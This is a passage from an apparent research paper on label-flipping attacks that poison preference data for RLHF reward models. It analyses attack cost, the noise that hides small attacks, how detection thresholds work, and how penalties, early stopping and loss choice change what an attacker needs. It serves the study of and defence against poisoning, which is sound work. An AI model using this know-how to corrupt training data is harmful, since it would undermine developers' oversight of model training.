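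The bound does not give a usable number for a particular dataset, because $C$ is unspecified and $\gamma$ falls quickly as rewards grow, from about 0.2 at $LB=1$ to 0.007 at $LB=5$. Under the standard large-sample approximation for logistic regression, the root-mean-square error is about $2\sqrt{n/N}$ if annotators are almost evenly split on every pair. For HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs ($N$) and 4,096 features ($n$), this is 0.32, because small errors in thousands of weights add up. An error of that size is enough to turn a predicted probability of 0.50 into 0.58.

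Zhu and colleagues guarantee that a best fit exists by limiting the size of the weights. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, drop that limit in the original Bradley–Terry setting, where each item has its own score. They show that a finite best fit is likely to exist when the comparisons carry enough Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the data constrain the scores. Each comparison contributes in proportion to $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$, where $d$ is the difference between the two scores. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0066 for a difference of 5, about one thirty-eighth as much.

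The fitted reward weight is also easier to shift when preferences are lopsided. Suppose a model has one feature and is fitted to 1,000 pairs that all have a feature difference of 1. If annotators prefer the first response in 993 pairs, the fitted weight is $\log(993/7)=4.96$, and flipping ten of those labels reduces it to 4.06. If annotators split 500 to 500, flipping ten labels the same way moves the weight only from 0 to −0.04. The flips in the lopsided case don't reverse the ranking, but they change the policy, which depends on the size of reward differences as well as their sign.

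### Chance variation measured in flips

An attack usually pushes the reward in a particular direction, so the relevant noise is the noise in that direction. For a unit vector $v$, the component of pair $i$'s feature difference is $v^\top\delta_i$. If the labels are independent,

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(v^\top\Phi\hat\theta\big)=\sum_{i=1}^N (v^\top\delta_i)^2\,\theta_i(1-\theta_i).$$

When no component exceeds 1 in size, the variance of the sum is at most $N/4$ and its standard deviation is at most $\sqrt N/2$, or about 200 for HH-RLHF. Flipping the label of a pair with a component of 1 changes the sum by exactly 1, so at most about 200 such flips, or 0.12 per cent of the labels, are needed to move the sum by one standard deviation of chance variation.

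The noise reaches this maximum only if annotators are evenly split on every pair. Disagreement rates give a more realistic value. Two independent labels for a pair differ with probability $2\theta_i(1-\theta_i)$, so the average variance per label is half the disagreement rate. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a framework for generating preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 sampled items, compared with 60 to 75 per cent elsewhere. In a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, 80 per cent agreement implies a standard deviation of about 127 flips, and 60 per cent implies about 179.

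People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. Agreement was 73.9 per cent when they had first judged one response much better and 58.6 per cent when they had judged it slightly better. The sample is small, but we would expect 68 per cent agreement if every label had an 80 per cent chance of going one way. The noise would then be about 160 flips, even if one person labelled everything.

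AI annotators seem more consistent than human ones, though they still disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20 per cent of samples in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Replacing human annotators with a model may reduce random variation, but every label then reflects that model's standards.

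### Disagreement that does not average out

The limit of 200 flips applies to independent labels, but much human disagreement is systematic. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found that annotators clearly diverged on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. They traced most of the disagreement to ambiguous prompts or to personal taste, such as how long or how technical an answer should be, and less of it to annotator error.

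Differences in taste among annotators can shift the fit by more than random noise does. Suppose 40 annotators divide HH-RLHF evenly, and their probabilities of preferring the longer response have a standard deviation of two percentage points. If every pair has a length difference of 1, hiring a different 40 people would typically move the sum by $0.02\,N/\sqrt{40}$, or about 510 flips. Collecting more pairs from the same people doesn't help, because this variation grows in proportion to $N$, while random noise grows only as $\sqrt N$.

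Choosing whose labels to keep can matter even more. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent annotators from existing feedback data. This reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These were ratings rather than pairwise preferences, so the figures don't convert directly into label flips, but they suggest that an ordinary data-quality decision can change far more labels than a small attack would.

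Developers often combine several labels by majority vote, which changes how much influence one dishonest annotator has. With three annotators per pair, reversing one vote changes the final label only if the other two disagree. If each of them prefers the first response with probability $p$, they disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. If the defender averages the votes instead, reversing one vote always changes the label by a third. Majority voting therefore gives a single annotator more influence on pairs where less than about 79 per cent of annotators prefer the more popular response, and less influence on pairs with stronger agreement.

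Majority voting also discards information about how contested a pair was. Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley–Terry reward model on the majority labels in MultiPref and another on all the individual labels. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the majority-label model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the individual-label model. On pairs where annotators preferred different responses, both models were about as decisive as on pairs where annotators agreed.

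### Detecting a small attack and calling it successful

A defender who suspects an attack on one feature could ask new annotators to relabel every pair and then compare the two label-weighted sums. Because both sets of labels are noisy, the difference has a standard deviation of up to 283 flips for a dataset the size of HH-RLHF. An attack would be detectable at the 5 per cent significance level if it used about 560 well-placed flips. If the defender checks all 4,096 features and keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, the threshold rises to about 1,240 flips, or 0.8 per cent of the labels.

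Checking each annotator separately is more sensitive. An annotator who supplies 2.5 per cent of the labels handles 4,020 pairs. If the defender relabels only those, about 90 flips would be enough to stand out on a single feature. But an honest annotator whose taste differs from the others' by two percentage points would shift the sum by about 80 flips. The test can show that an annotator is unusual, but it can't distinguish dishonesty from taste.

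Chance also makes it harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Researchers can measure the exact effect of a set of flips by training on the same labels with and without them. To judge whether that effect is large, they also need to know how much the reward model varies between honest sets of labels. An attack whose effect in some direction is equivalent to fewer than 200 flips may produce a reward model that honest labelling could easily have produced.

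An attacker who cannot see the other labels needs extra flips as a margin of safety. If the aim is to push one feature at least a given distance, about 330 extra flips give a 95 per cent chance of success in the worst case. That is a small addition to an attack of 5,000 flips but more than quadruples the size of an attack of 100. If the aim is to reach a target reward exactly, no number of extra flips is enough, because noise affects every direction and the attacker doesn't know which way it pushes, so the target has to include a tolerance.

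The defender's guarantee needs a similar correction. A minimum of 500 flips, calculated from label probabilities, is based on the average sum, and the sum in any one dataset can differ. In the worst case, there is a 5 per cent chance that honest labels have already moved the sum 330 flips toward the target, so the attacker needs only 170 more. A defender who has the clean labels can avoid this problem by calculating the minimum from them.

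### Rounding to whole labels

When the clean labels are whole numbers, the smallest attack needs at most $n$ fractional changes, which limits the total rounding error. With one annotator per pair, rounding to the nearest whole label changes each fractional entry by at most one half. For $n = 4{,}096$, the errors total 2,048 flips in the worst case, when they all push the same way. If the fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are unrelated to the features, they mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n/12}$, or 18 flips. The rounding error does not grow with the number of pairs $N$, but the size of an attack that flips a fixed share of labels does, so rounding matters less as $N/n$ increases.

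Kusaka and colleagues measured this effect on synthetic data. They fitted one reward model to the original attack's labels and another to the cheaper attack's rounded labels. They then divided the average difference between the two models' predicted probabilities by the average change that the original attack had caused. This ratio, the performance loss rate, is 0 if the cheaper attack has exactly the same effect as the original. With one annotator per pair, it fell to around 0.1 when $N$ was large, and it was lower with more annotators per pair.

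A rough calculation gives a similar value. If rounding errors behave as described and the original attack flips a random share $f$ of the labels, the loss rate should be about $\sqrt{n/(12fN)}$. For $f=0.1$, this is 0.09 with 100 pairs per feature and 0.29 with ten. The linear programme can therefore save attackers the most flips in large datasets, where the loss is small.

The experiment tests only the effect of rounding probabilities to whole labels. The clean labels in the synthetic data were unanimous, so they contained no sampling noise, and Kusaka and colleagues compared models fitted by minimising the loss on the resulting labels. A loss rate of 0.1 supports using whole labels in place of probabilities, but it doesn't measure how well the attack would work if the other annotators' labels were uncertain.

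### Directions that few pairs cover

The best fit is unique as long as the feature differences in the data span the feature space. A single pair can cover a direction, but the fitted reward in that direction then depends almost entirely on that pair's label.

The number of flips needed to change a feature's weight depends on how many pairs differ in that feature. The table below assumes that the feature difference is 1 in some pairs and 0 in the rest, that annotators are evenly split, and that the other features have no effect.

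| Pairs in which the feature differs | Flips that move the weight from 0 to 1 | Standard deviation of the weight due to sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 2,311 | 0.02 |
| 160,800 | 37,154 | 0.005 |

In a dataset of 160,800 pairs, the 23 flips in the first row are 0.014 per cent of the labels. They would barely affect the model's overall accuracy, but they would move the weight by five times its sampling error. The linear programme already reflects this, since it gives a low attack cost for any target that differs from the clean reward mainly in poorly covered directions. A single average attack cost for a dataset would hide it.

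Weakly determined rewards matter because the next stage of training favors responses with high scores. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the defender collects. If the defender lowers the scores of responses that the data cover poorly, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Lowering these scores should also limit what an attacker can gain by flipping a few comparisons that involve rare kinds of response. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in standard RLHF has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy close to text that the data cover.

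Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure coverage with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two reward functions the model could represent, they divide the mean squared disagreement on the training comparisons by the disagreement on the responses that matter at test time. Connectivity, $\lambda$, is the smallest such ratio over all pairs of reward functions. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the training pairs' covariance matrix after rescaling by the test responses' covariance matrix. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, two reward functions can agree almost completely on the training comparisons but differ greatly on the test responses.

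Their error bound applies to any class of reward functions with scores of at most $B$ in size, provided that the class contains the true reward $r^*$:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta\hat r-\Delta r^*)^2\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\lambda\,c_B}\left(\hat{\mathfrak R}+M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\varepsilon)}{N}}\right).$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the reward difference on a pair, $c_B$ and $M_B$ depend only on $B$, and the Rademacher complexity $\hat{\mathfrak R}$ measures how well the class can fit random labels. The complexity of a linear class with bounded weights typically falls as $1/\sqrt N$, so this bound on the squared error shrinks more slowly than the $1/N$ rate of Zhu and colleagues. But it also covers neural networks and errors outside the training data.

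An error in the reward reverses a ranking only if it exceeds the margin, the true difference between two responses' rewards. For any threshold $k>0$, Pukdee and colleagues show that

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\Pr\big(|\Delta r^*|\ge k\big)-\frac{D\cdot\text{complexity}}{k^2\lambda},$$

where $D$ is a constant and the complexity term comes from the error bound. Large margins and high connectivity both raise the guaranteed accuracy. An attacker who wants to reverse a ranking likewise has to overcome the margin, and in a poorly connected direction this may take few flips.

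To test the theory on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each a linear layer on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model was trained on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They evaluated all four on UltraFeedback comparisons that another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
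| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of the models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to poor coverage, since those datasets concentrate on safety while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The evidence is suggestive, but four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of their other differences. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity, yet the model trained on it is no less accurate.

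The margins are also suspiciously large. If they are on the usual Bradley–Terry scale, a margin of 10 implies odds of about 22,000 to 1, far more certainty than human agreement rates justify. With 4,096 features, 10,000 pairs give only 2.4 pairs per feature. That is close to the range in which Candès and Sur found that a model can separate the labels perfectly, which makes the best-fitting weights infinite. Some of these models may therefore be poor examples of optimal recovery, even though their features were frozen.

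Low connectivity makes an approximate attack harder to judge. HH-RLHF's connectivity is 0.00033, so a root-mean-square error on the training comparisons could be up to 55 times as large on the test comparisons. This worst case is probably exaggerated, because connectivity is estimated from a finite sample in thousands of dimensions. For example, UltraFeedback has a connectivity of only 0.0009 with its own test data, although identical distributions would give 1. Still, an attack that matches the target reward on the labelled pairs, except for small errors from rounding or noise, may miss it on other prompts.

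### When no reward function fits the preferences

More data reduce sampling noise, but they can't help if no reward function matches people's preferences. Fang and colleagues point out that ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, each with its own preference probability, while a Bradley–Terry model describes all 45 probabilities with nine independent score differences. Pukdee and colleagues show that such a model fits exactly if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws. They warn that it may not fit if, for example, developers produce the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

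When the model doesn't fit, training still has a well-defined result. The loss can be written as

$$\mathcal L(r;\theta)=\text{constant}+\sum_{i=1}^N D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\theta_i\,\|\,\sigma(d_i)\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the reward difference on pair $i$ and each term is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities of a label. The exact minimiser is thus the reward function whose predictions come closest to the real preferences, averaged over the comparisons in the data. Pukdee and colleagues call this a KL projection.

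They checked the result with two sets of synthetic preferences among 16 items. One set followed the Bradley–Terry model. They altered the other so that no scores could reproduce it, but kept its projection the same. In the table, reward error is the root-mean-square distance from this shared projection, and probability error is the average error in predicted preferences, in percentage points.

| Comparisons | Reward error, model fits | Probability error, model fits | Reward error, model does not fit | Probability error, model does not fit |
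|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 6.9 | 0.253 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 5.4 | 0.210 | 9.2 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 2.9 | 0.103 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 2.8 | 0.073 | 6.6 |

The reward error fell whether or not the model fitted, so training approached the same reward function. The probability error fell much less when the model did not fit. A defender could therefore recover the projection almost perfectly and still have a reward model that predicts people's preferences inaccurately.

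The equivalence of labels still holds under this kind of failure, because it depends only on the form of the loss and not on where the labels come from. Equivalent labels therefore have the same projection. For frozen features, the linear programme and its bounds remain valid even if human preferences are cyclic.

Rewards fitted to cyclic preferences cannot reproduce those preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8, and annotators compare the three pairs equally often. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair. People with no preferences would produce the same reward model. An attacker can therefore reach a target reward without making the labels match the preferences that the target predicts.

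The clean reward also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If annotators compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, with the same probabilities as before, the fitted scores become about 0.24 for A, 0 for C and −0.24 for B. The model now ranks A above C, although 80 per cent of people prefer C. The attack therefore starts from a different reward, which changes the cost of reaching a given target even though nobody has flipped a label.

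A poor Bradley–Terry fit doesn't matter to an attacker who wants a particular policy, because the policy depends on the reward function, whether or not that function describes anyone's preferences. It matters more to a defender who wants to interpret the attack cost as the number of false labels needed to misrepresent what people want. When the model doesn't fit, a reward function fitted to honest labels already misrepresents those preferences to some extent, and the calculated cost measures only the distance between two projections onto the model.

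## Regularisation, early stopping and the choice of loss

Noisy labels and cyclic preferences change where the minimum of the loss lies, but the cost calculation still assumes that training reaches it. Developers often stop earlier on purpose, and some add a penalty or use a different loss. With frozen features, such training still produces the same reward model from two equivalent sets of labels, provided that every step uses all the pairs and the loss has a suitable form. But that model is usually not the target reward.

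### How long developers train

*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, describes training for one epoch (a single pass through the data) as common practice, but cites four recent works that got strong results with two or more. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's developers tried training their reward model for longer, but a single epoch worked best. Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) states that reward models memorise the training pairs and that performance collapses on a second epoch.

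These developers trained whole networks, which can memorise more than a linear layer can. But in theory, stopping early also helps when only a linear layer with many features is trained. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies noisy labels that some weights still separate perfectly, because there are at least as many features as observations. If gradient descent stops at the right moment, its predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. If it runs indefinitely, the error in those probabilities does not vanish, and the expected loss on new data is infinite. The right moment depends on the true weights, which no developer knows, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it. Still, a defender in this position has no reason to want the exact best fit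 to the labels.

### Two claims about low-cost labels

The attack cost calculation supports two claims. Both are true under optimal recovery, but imperfect training affects them differently. The relative claim is that the lower-cost labels produce the same reward model as the original attack's labels, and the absolute claim is that the lower-cost labels produce the target reward.

The relative claim is enough for an attacker who already has a working attack and wants the same effect with fewer flips. The absolute claim matters to an attacker who has chosen a particular reward function in advance, and to a defender who wants to know how many flips it would take to reach that function.

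### Equivalent labels under incomplete training

Suppose the defender adds a quadratic penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\mathbf r\|^2$ to the logistic loss. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla\mathcal L(\mathbf r)=\Phi\,\sigma(\Phi^\top\mathbf r)-\Phi\theta+\lambda\mathbf r .$$

The labels still appear only in $\Phi\theta$. Gradient descent computes each new set of weights from the current weights and this gradient. If two runs start from the same weights and their labels are equivalent, their first steps are identical, and so is every later step. The defender therefore gets the same reward model from either set of labels after any number of steps.

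In the example with six pairs and one feature, flipping the first three labels and flipping only the fourth both give $\Phi\theta=3$. At a weight of zero, the unpenalised gradient is $4.5-3=1.5$ in both cases. One step with a learning rate of 0.05 therefore moves the weight to −0.075, well short of the final −0.377.

The argument covers any deterministic method that computes its steps from the full loss and its gradient, including those with momentum or adaptive step sizes. It also covers any penalty that does not involve the labels. Patrini and colleagues prove the corresponding factorisation for penalties on the size of the fitted function, including non-linear functions built from kernels. Yang and colleagues prove that each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, and their result already allows for such a penalty.

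The relative claim therefore holds under a weaker condition than optimal recovery. Kusaka and colleagues derive it for a unique minimiser. With full-batch training from a fixed starting point, however, training doesn't have to reach a minimum and the loss doesn't have to have a unique one, because identical steps produce identical weights, even in directions that no preference pair covers.

The two runs must also stop at the same step. A fixed number of steps ensures this, and so does a rule based on the training loss, since the loss is the same for both sets of labels. A rule based on training accuracy may stop them at different steps, because accuracy depends on individual labels.

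### Mini-batches and the order of the data

In practice, as Liu and colleagues note, developers train reward models on mini-batches, so each step uses only a few labels. Labels that are equivalent over the whole dataset are generally not equivalent within a batch. The table shows the weight in the six-pair example after one pass, starting from zero, with one pair per step and a learning rate of 0.1.

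| Order of the pairs | First three labels flipped | Only the fourth flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | −0.113 | −0.177 |
| 6 to 1 | −0.114 | −0.099 |

The single flip is more effective in the first ordering and less effective in the second. Each step depends on where the earlier steps left the weight, so a label's influence can depend on when training reaches it.

Averaging over many runs removes most of the difference. With a squared loss and pairs drawn at random with replacement, the average weight follows the full-batch path exactly, because the expected step is linear in the weight and depends on the labels only through $\Phi\theta$. With the logistic loss, the average follows that path approximately. But a defender usually trains the final reward model once, so the attacker has to accept the order in which that run draws the pairs.

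The effect is probably small for a large attack. Suppose the original attack flips 8,000 labels and an equivalent attack flips 5,000 different ones, so the two sets of labels disagree on 13,000 pairs. Suppose also that training makes a single pass through the data in random order, while the learning rate falls to zero along a cosine curve. Early labels then count for up to twice the average and late ones for almost nothing. If no pair's component in a given direction exceeds 1, the difference this uneven weighting creates between the two label-weighted sums has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{13{,}000/2}$, or about 81 flips, which is 1 per cent of the original attack. For attacks of 80 and 50 flips, the bound is about 8 flips, or 10 per cent of the original attack. The estimate leaves out the interaction between steps that the table illustrates.

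Holding out data has a similar effect. If the defender sets aside a random fifth of the pairs to decide when to stop training, the two sets of labels no longer have the same sum over the remaining pairs. For the larger attack, the difference between the two sums has a standard deviation of at most about 46 flips.

A training schedule with several stages can matter more, because it makes some labels systematically more influential than others. Cohere's developers first trained on about 4 million lower-quality samples in batches of 1,024, and then on about 350,000 high-quality samples in batches of 16. If the steps were plain gradient steps at the peak learning rates, a label in the second stage would move the weights nearly five times as far as one in the first. They had also relabelled the first-stage data with an ensemble of reward models, which would overwrite an annotator's flips. An attacker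 who treated all labels as interchangeable would therefore badly misjudge which ones to flip.

Nemotron-Cascade's developers used AdamW, an adaptive optimiser that scales its steps by a running average of squared mini-batch gradients. Those squares depend on individual labels, so even averaging over many orders does not fully restore the equivalence.

Patrini and colleagues describe a form of stochastic gradient descent, μSGD, that would preserve the equivalence between sets of labels. It estimates the label-free part of the gradient from one example at a time but adds the label-weighted sum for the whole dataset at every step. Two runs with the same random draws and equivalent labels therefore remain identical. On noisy labels, μSGD often had a lower test error than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. If a defender used μSGD, the attacker's relative claim would be exact.

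### Which losses preserve the equivalence

Let $\ell(m)$ be the loss on a pair when the reward model favours the labelled response by a margin $m$. A pair with label probability $\theta_i$ and reward difference $d_i$ contributes

$$\theta_i\,\ell(d_i)+(1-\theta_i)\,\ell(-d_i)=\ell(-d_i)+\theta_i\big[\ell(d_i)-\ell(-d_i)\big].$$

The label multiplies only the bracketed term. If $\ell(m)-\ell(-m)=-cm$ for some constant $c$, the label terms add up to $-c\,\mathbf r^\top\Phi\theta$, and equivalent labels give the same loss for every $\theta$. Patrini and colleagues use this condition in their proof and call losses that satisfy it linear-odd.

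The condition is also necessary for the equivalence to hold on every dataset. Let $g(m)=\ell(m)-\ell(-m)$, and consider three pairs that differ in a single feature, by $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Raising the first two label probabilities by a small amount and lowering the third by the same amount leaves $\Phi\theta$ unchanged. The gradient also stays the same only if $g(ar)+g(br)-g((a+b)r)$ is constant in the weight $r$. This expression is zero at $r=0$, so it is zero everywhere. Hence $g(x+y)=g(x)+g(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$, and the only continuous functions with this property are linear.

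The logistic loss has $c=1$ and the squared loss $(1-m)^2$ has $c=4$. Label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and a label of 0 with $\varepsilon$, preserves the condition. For the logistic loss, it reduces $c$ to $1-2\varepsilon$, so each flip has slightly less effect. *Command A* used a soft label of 0.999 for its most trusted pairs, which reduces the effect of a flip by 0.2 per cent.

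The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, is not linear-odd, because $g(m)$ equals $-2m$ for margins between −1 and 1 but has half that slope outside this range. A label therefore has less influence once the reward model's margin on the pair exceeds 1 in absolute value. This happens because the hinge loss requires each pair to be ranked correctly by a margin of at least 1. Removing that requirement gives the perceptron loss, $\max(0,-m)$, which is linear-odd.

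The logistic loss behaves the same way. Some developers add a required margin $k$ to the Bradley–Terry loss, which becomes $\log(1+e^{k-m})$. The slope of $g$ is then $-2\sigma(k)$ at zero and approaches −1 for large margins. With $k=1$, the label of an evenly matched pair counts 1.46 times as much as that of a pair with a large margin.

The table gives the exact minimiser in the six-pair example for each loss.

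| Loss | Clean labels | First three flipped | Only the fourth flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.377 | −0.377 | −0.377 |
| Logistic with a penalty of $\lambda=1$ | 0.295 | −0.295 | −0.295 |
| Logistic with smoothing of $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.294 | −0.294 | −0.294 |
| Squared | 0.176 | −0.176 | −0.176 |
| Logistic with a required margin of 1 | 0.63 | −0.80 | −0.58 |
| Hinge | 0.33 to 1 | −1 | −0.5 to −0.33 |

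For the first four losses, one flip has the same effect as three. For the last two, one flip has a weaker effect than three but still reverses the sign of the weight. The hinge loss has no unique minimiser for two of the three sets of labels.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of human preferences from NVIDIA, uses a scaled version of the Bradley–Terry loss, citing earlier evidence that it works better than the plain loss or the one with a margin term. Scaling multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the annotator's preference. The loss remains linear-odd, but the attacker must multiply each pair's feature difference by that strength before computing the sum. If annotators had marked the first three preferences in the example as three times as strong as the fourth, the two attacks would no longer be equivalent, because flipping those three would shift the sum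 by 9, while flipping the fourth would still shift it by only 3.

Other reward models do not use pairwise labels. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared Bradley–Terry training with regression on ratings of individual responses, using two sets of annotations for the same samples. Regression did much better across the models tested. With regression, a dishonest annotator would falsify ratings instead of flipping labels, so the attack cost would need a different unit. The equivalence has a counterpart for ratings, though. With squared error and frozen features, ratings affect the fit only through the sum of the features weighted by the ratings, so different sets of false ratings can also produce the same reward model.

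### How a penalty changes the target

The absolute claim fails as soon as the defender adds a penalty. With $\lambda=1$, both attacks in the example produce −0.295, not the target of −0.377. To reach a target $\mathbf r_A$ under a quadratic penalty, the labels must satisfy

$$\Phi\theta=\Phi\,\sigma(\Phi^\top\mathbf r_A)+\lambda\mathbf r_A .$$

For a target of −0.377, the right-hand side is $3-0.377=2.623$. The clean sum is 6, so the attacker must shift it by 3.377 instead of 3. The minimum attack cost rises proportionally more, from 1 to 1.377, because the fourth pair can shift the sum by at most 3 and the remaining 0.377 has to come from pairs whose flips are a third as effective.

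A penalty can also reduce the cost of an attack. Suppose the attacker wants to weaken the clean weight of 0.377 to 0.2 without reversing it. Under optimal recovery, this requires a shift of 0.666 and costs 0.222. A penalty of 1 already lowers the clean weight to 0.295, so the required shift falls to 0.466 and the cost to 0.155. The minimum cost calculated under optimal recovery is therefore not a safe lower bound for a defender who regularises, because it overstates the cost of attacks that push rewards in the same direction as the penalty.

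The extra shift, $\lambda\mathbf r_A$, does not depend on how many pairs cover a direction, so a penalty gives proportionally more protection where coverage is poor. If a feature differs by 1 in only 100 evenly split pairs, moving its weight from 0 to 1 takes 23 flips without a penalty and 33 with $\lambda=10$. If it differs in 10,000 pairs, the same penalty raises the number from 2,311 to 2,321. The drawback for the defender is that the penalty also shrinks the weights learned from honest preferences about rare features.

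An attacker who knows the penalty can allow for it. Yang and colleagues define the required shift as the gradient of the whole clean loss at the target, including the penalty, so their lower bound on the number of flips already accounts for it. They also show that if the loss curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, a leftover gradient of length $\epsilon$ at the target moves the fit by at most $\epsilon/\mu$. A quadratic penalty guarantees that $\mu\ge\lambda$, which limits how far apart rounding can push the fits to two nearly equivalent sets of labels. The penalty therefore makes the relative claim more robust, even though the absolute claim fails.

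Label smoothing affects the target much as a penalty does. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, reaching −0.377 in the example requires a shift of 3.375.

### How early stopping changes the target

For a run that stops early, an approximation shows how much further the attacker must shift the sum. Replace the loss near its minimum with a quadratic, let $h$ be its curvature in some direction, and let $T$ be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With small steps from zero, gradient descent covers a fraction $1-e^{-hT}$ of the distance to the minimum in that direction. To change the trained weight by a given amount, the attacker therefore has to shift the label-weighted sum by

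$$\frac{1}{1-e^{-hT}}$$

times as much as under optimal recovery. A quadratic penalty of $\lambda$ has the corresponding factor $1+\lambda/h$. Setting $\lambda=1/T$ makes the two easy to compare.

| $hT$ | Factor with early stopping | Factor with a penalty of $1/T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.33 |

Stopping early resembles adding a penalty that weakens as training continues. Wu and colleagues compare the two methods for smooth convex losses. They prove that the ratio between the lengths of the resulting weight vectors is between 0.585 and 3.415, and that the angle between the vectors is at most 45 degrees. These bounds are tight enough to explain why both methods prevent overfitting, but too loose for an attacker who wants one particular reward function, because two weight vectors 45 degrees apart can rank many responses differently.

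Because curvature varies between directions, early stopping changes the direction of the reward as well as its size. If annotators are evenly split on HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs and training runs until $hT=3$ for a feature that differs by 1 in every pair, the attacker needs only 5 per cent more shift than under optimal recovery. With the same training time, $hT$ is about 0.19 for a feature that differs in 10,000 of the pairs, and the attacker needs 5.9 times the shift. For a feature that differs in 100 pairs, the attacker would need over 500 times the shift, which is more than 100 labels can produce. Even if all 100 labels agreed, the weight would reach only about 0.004, whereas the exact minimiser would reach a weight of 1 after 23 flips.

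Assuming optimal recovery therefore greatly overstates the danger of attacks on rare features when the defender uses plain gradient descent and stops early. This may not hold for Adam and its variants, which take relatively larger steps for parameters with small gradients. The reward model could then learn a rare feature with its own weight almost as quickly as a common one, and early stopping would lose much of its protective effect.

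For any deterministic full-batch method, the final weights are a function of the sum $\Phi\theta$, even when training stops early. An attacker who knew the method and the stopping time could look for a sum that leads to the target, then use the same linear programme to find the labels that produce it at the lowest attack cost. The sum computed under optimal recovery would not work, because it would lead to different weights.

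### Separable labels

When some weights rank every pair as labelled, there is no minimum to reach and the stopping time determines the size of the rewards. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that after $t$ steps of gradient descent the weights are

$$\mathbf r(t)=\hat{\mathbf r}\log t+\boldsymbol\rho(t),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf r}$ is the shortest weight vector that ranks every pair correctly by a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\boldsymbol\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The weights therefore grow without limit while their direction approaches that of $\hat{\mathbf r}$, the maximum-margin direction.

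For example, in the version of the six-pair dataset with a second feature that differs only in the fourth pair, flipping the first three labels makes the labels separable and gives $\hat{\mathbf r}=(-1,4)$. The leading term is about $(-6.9,27.6)$ after 1,000 steps and twice that after a million. Only the direction matters for predicting which response an annotator prefers, but the policy depends on rewards divided by $\tau$, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving $\tau$, so two defenders who train on identical labels but stop at different times can get noticeably different policies.

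The relative claim does not help an attacker here, because separable labels have no equivalents. The absolute claim fails for any target of finite size. Even the maximum-margin direction poorly predicts the result of a real run. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, while the error in direction typically falls only as $1/\log t$, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps. They also note that adaptive methods such as Adam favour a different direction.

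A penalty or label smoothing restores a minimum at finite rewards, which makes the cost calculation meaningful again. With smoothing, the loss on a pair starts to rise once the margin is too large. For a soft label of 0.999, it is lowest at a reward difference of $\log(0.999/0.001)$, or about 6.9. If the features are rich enough to fit every pair independently, the minimiser gives each pair that difference in the direction of its label. An attacker then still has to flip every label that differs from the target's, but the size of the rewards no longer depends on when training stops, provided that training comes close to the minimum.

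## When the reward model's features are trained as well

When the features are frozen, the loss is convex and depends on the labels only through a single sum. Most developers instead train the whole network. The loss can then have several minimisers, and a label flip no longer has a fixed effect because the features change during training.

### Several best fits

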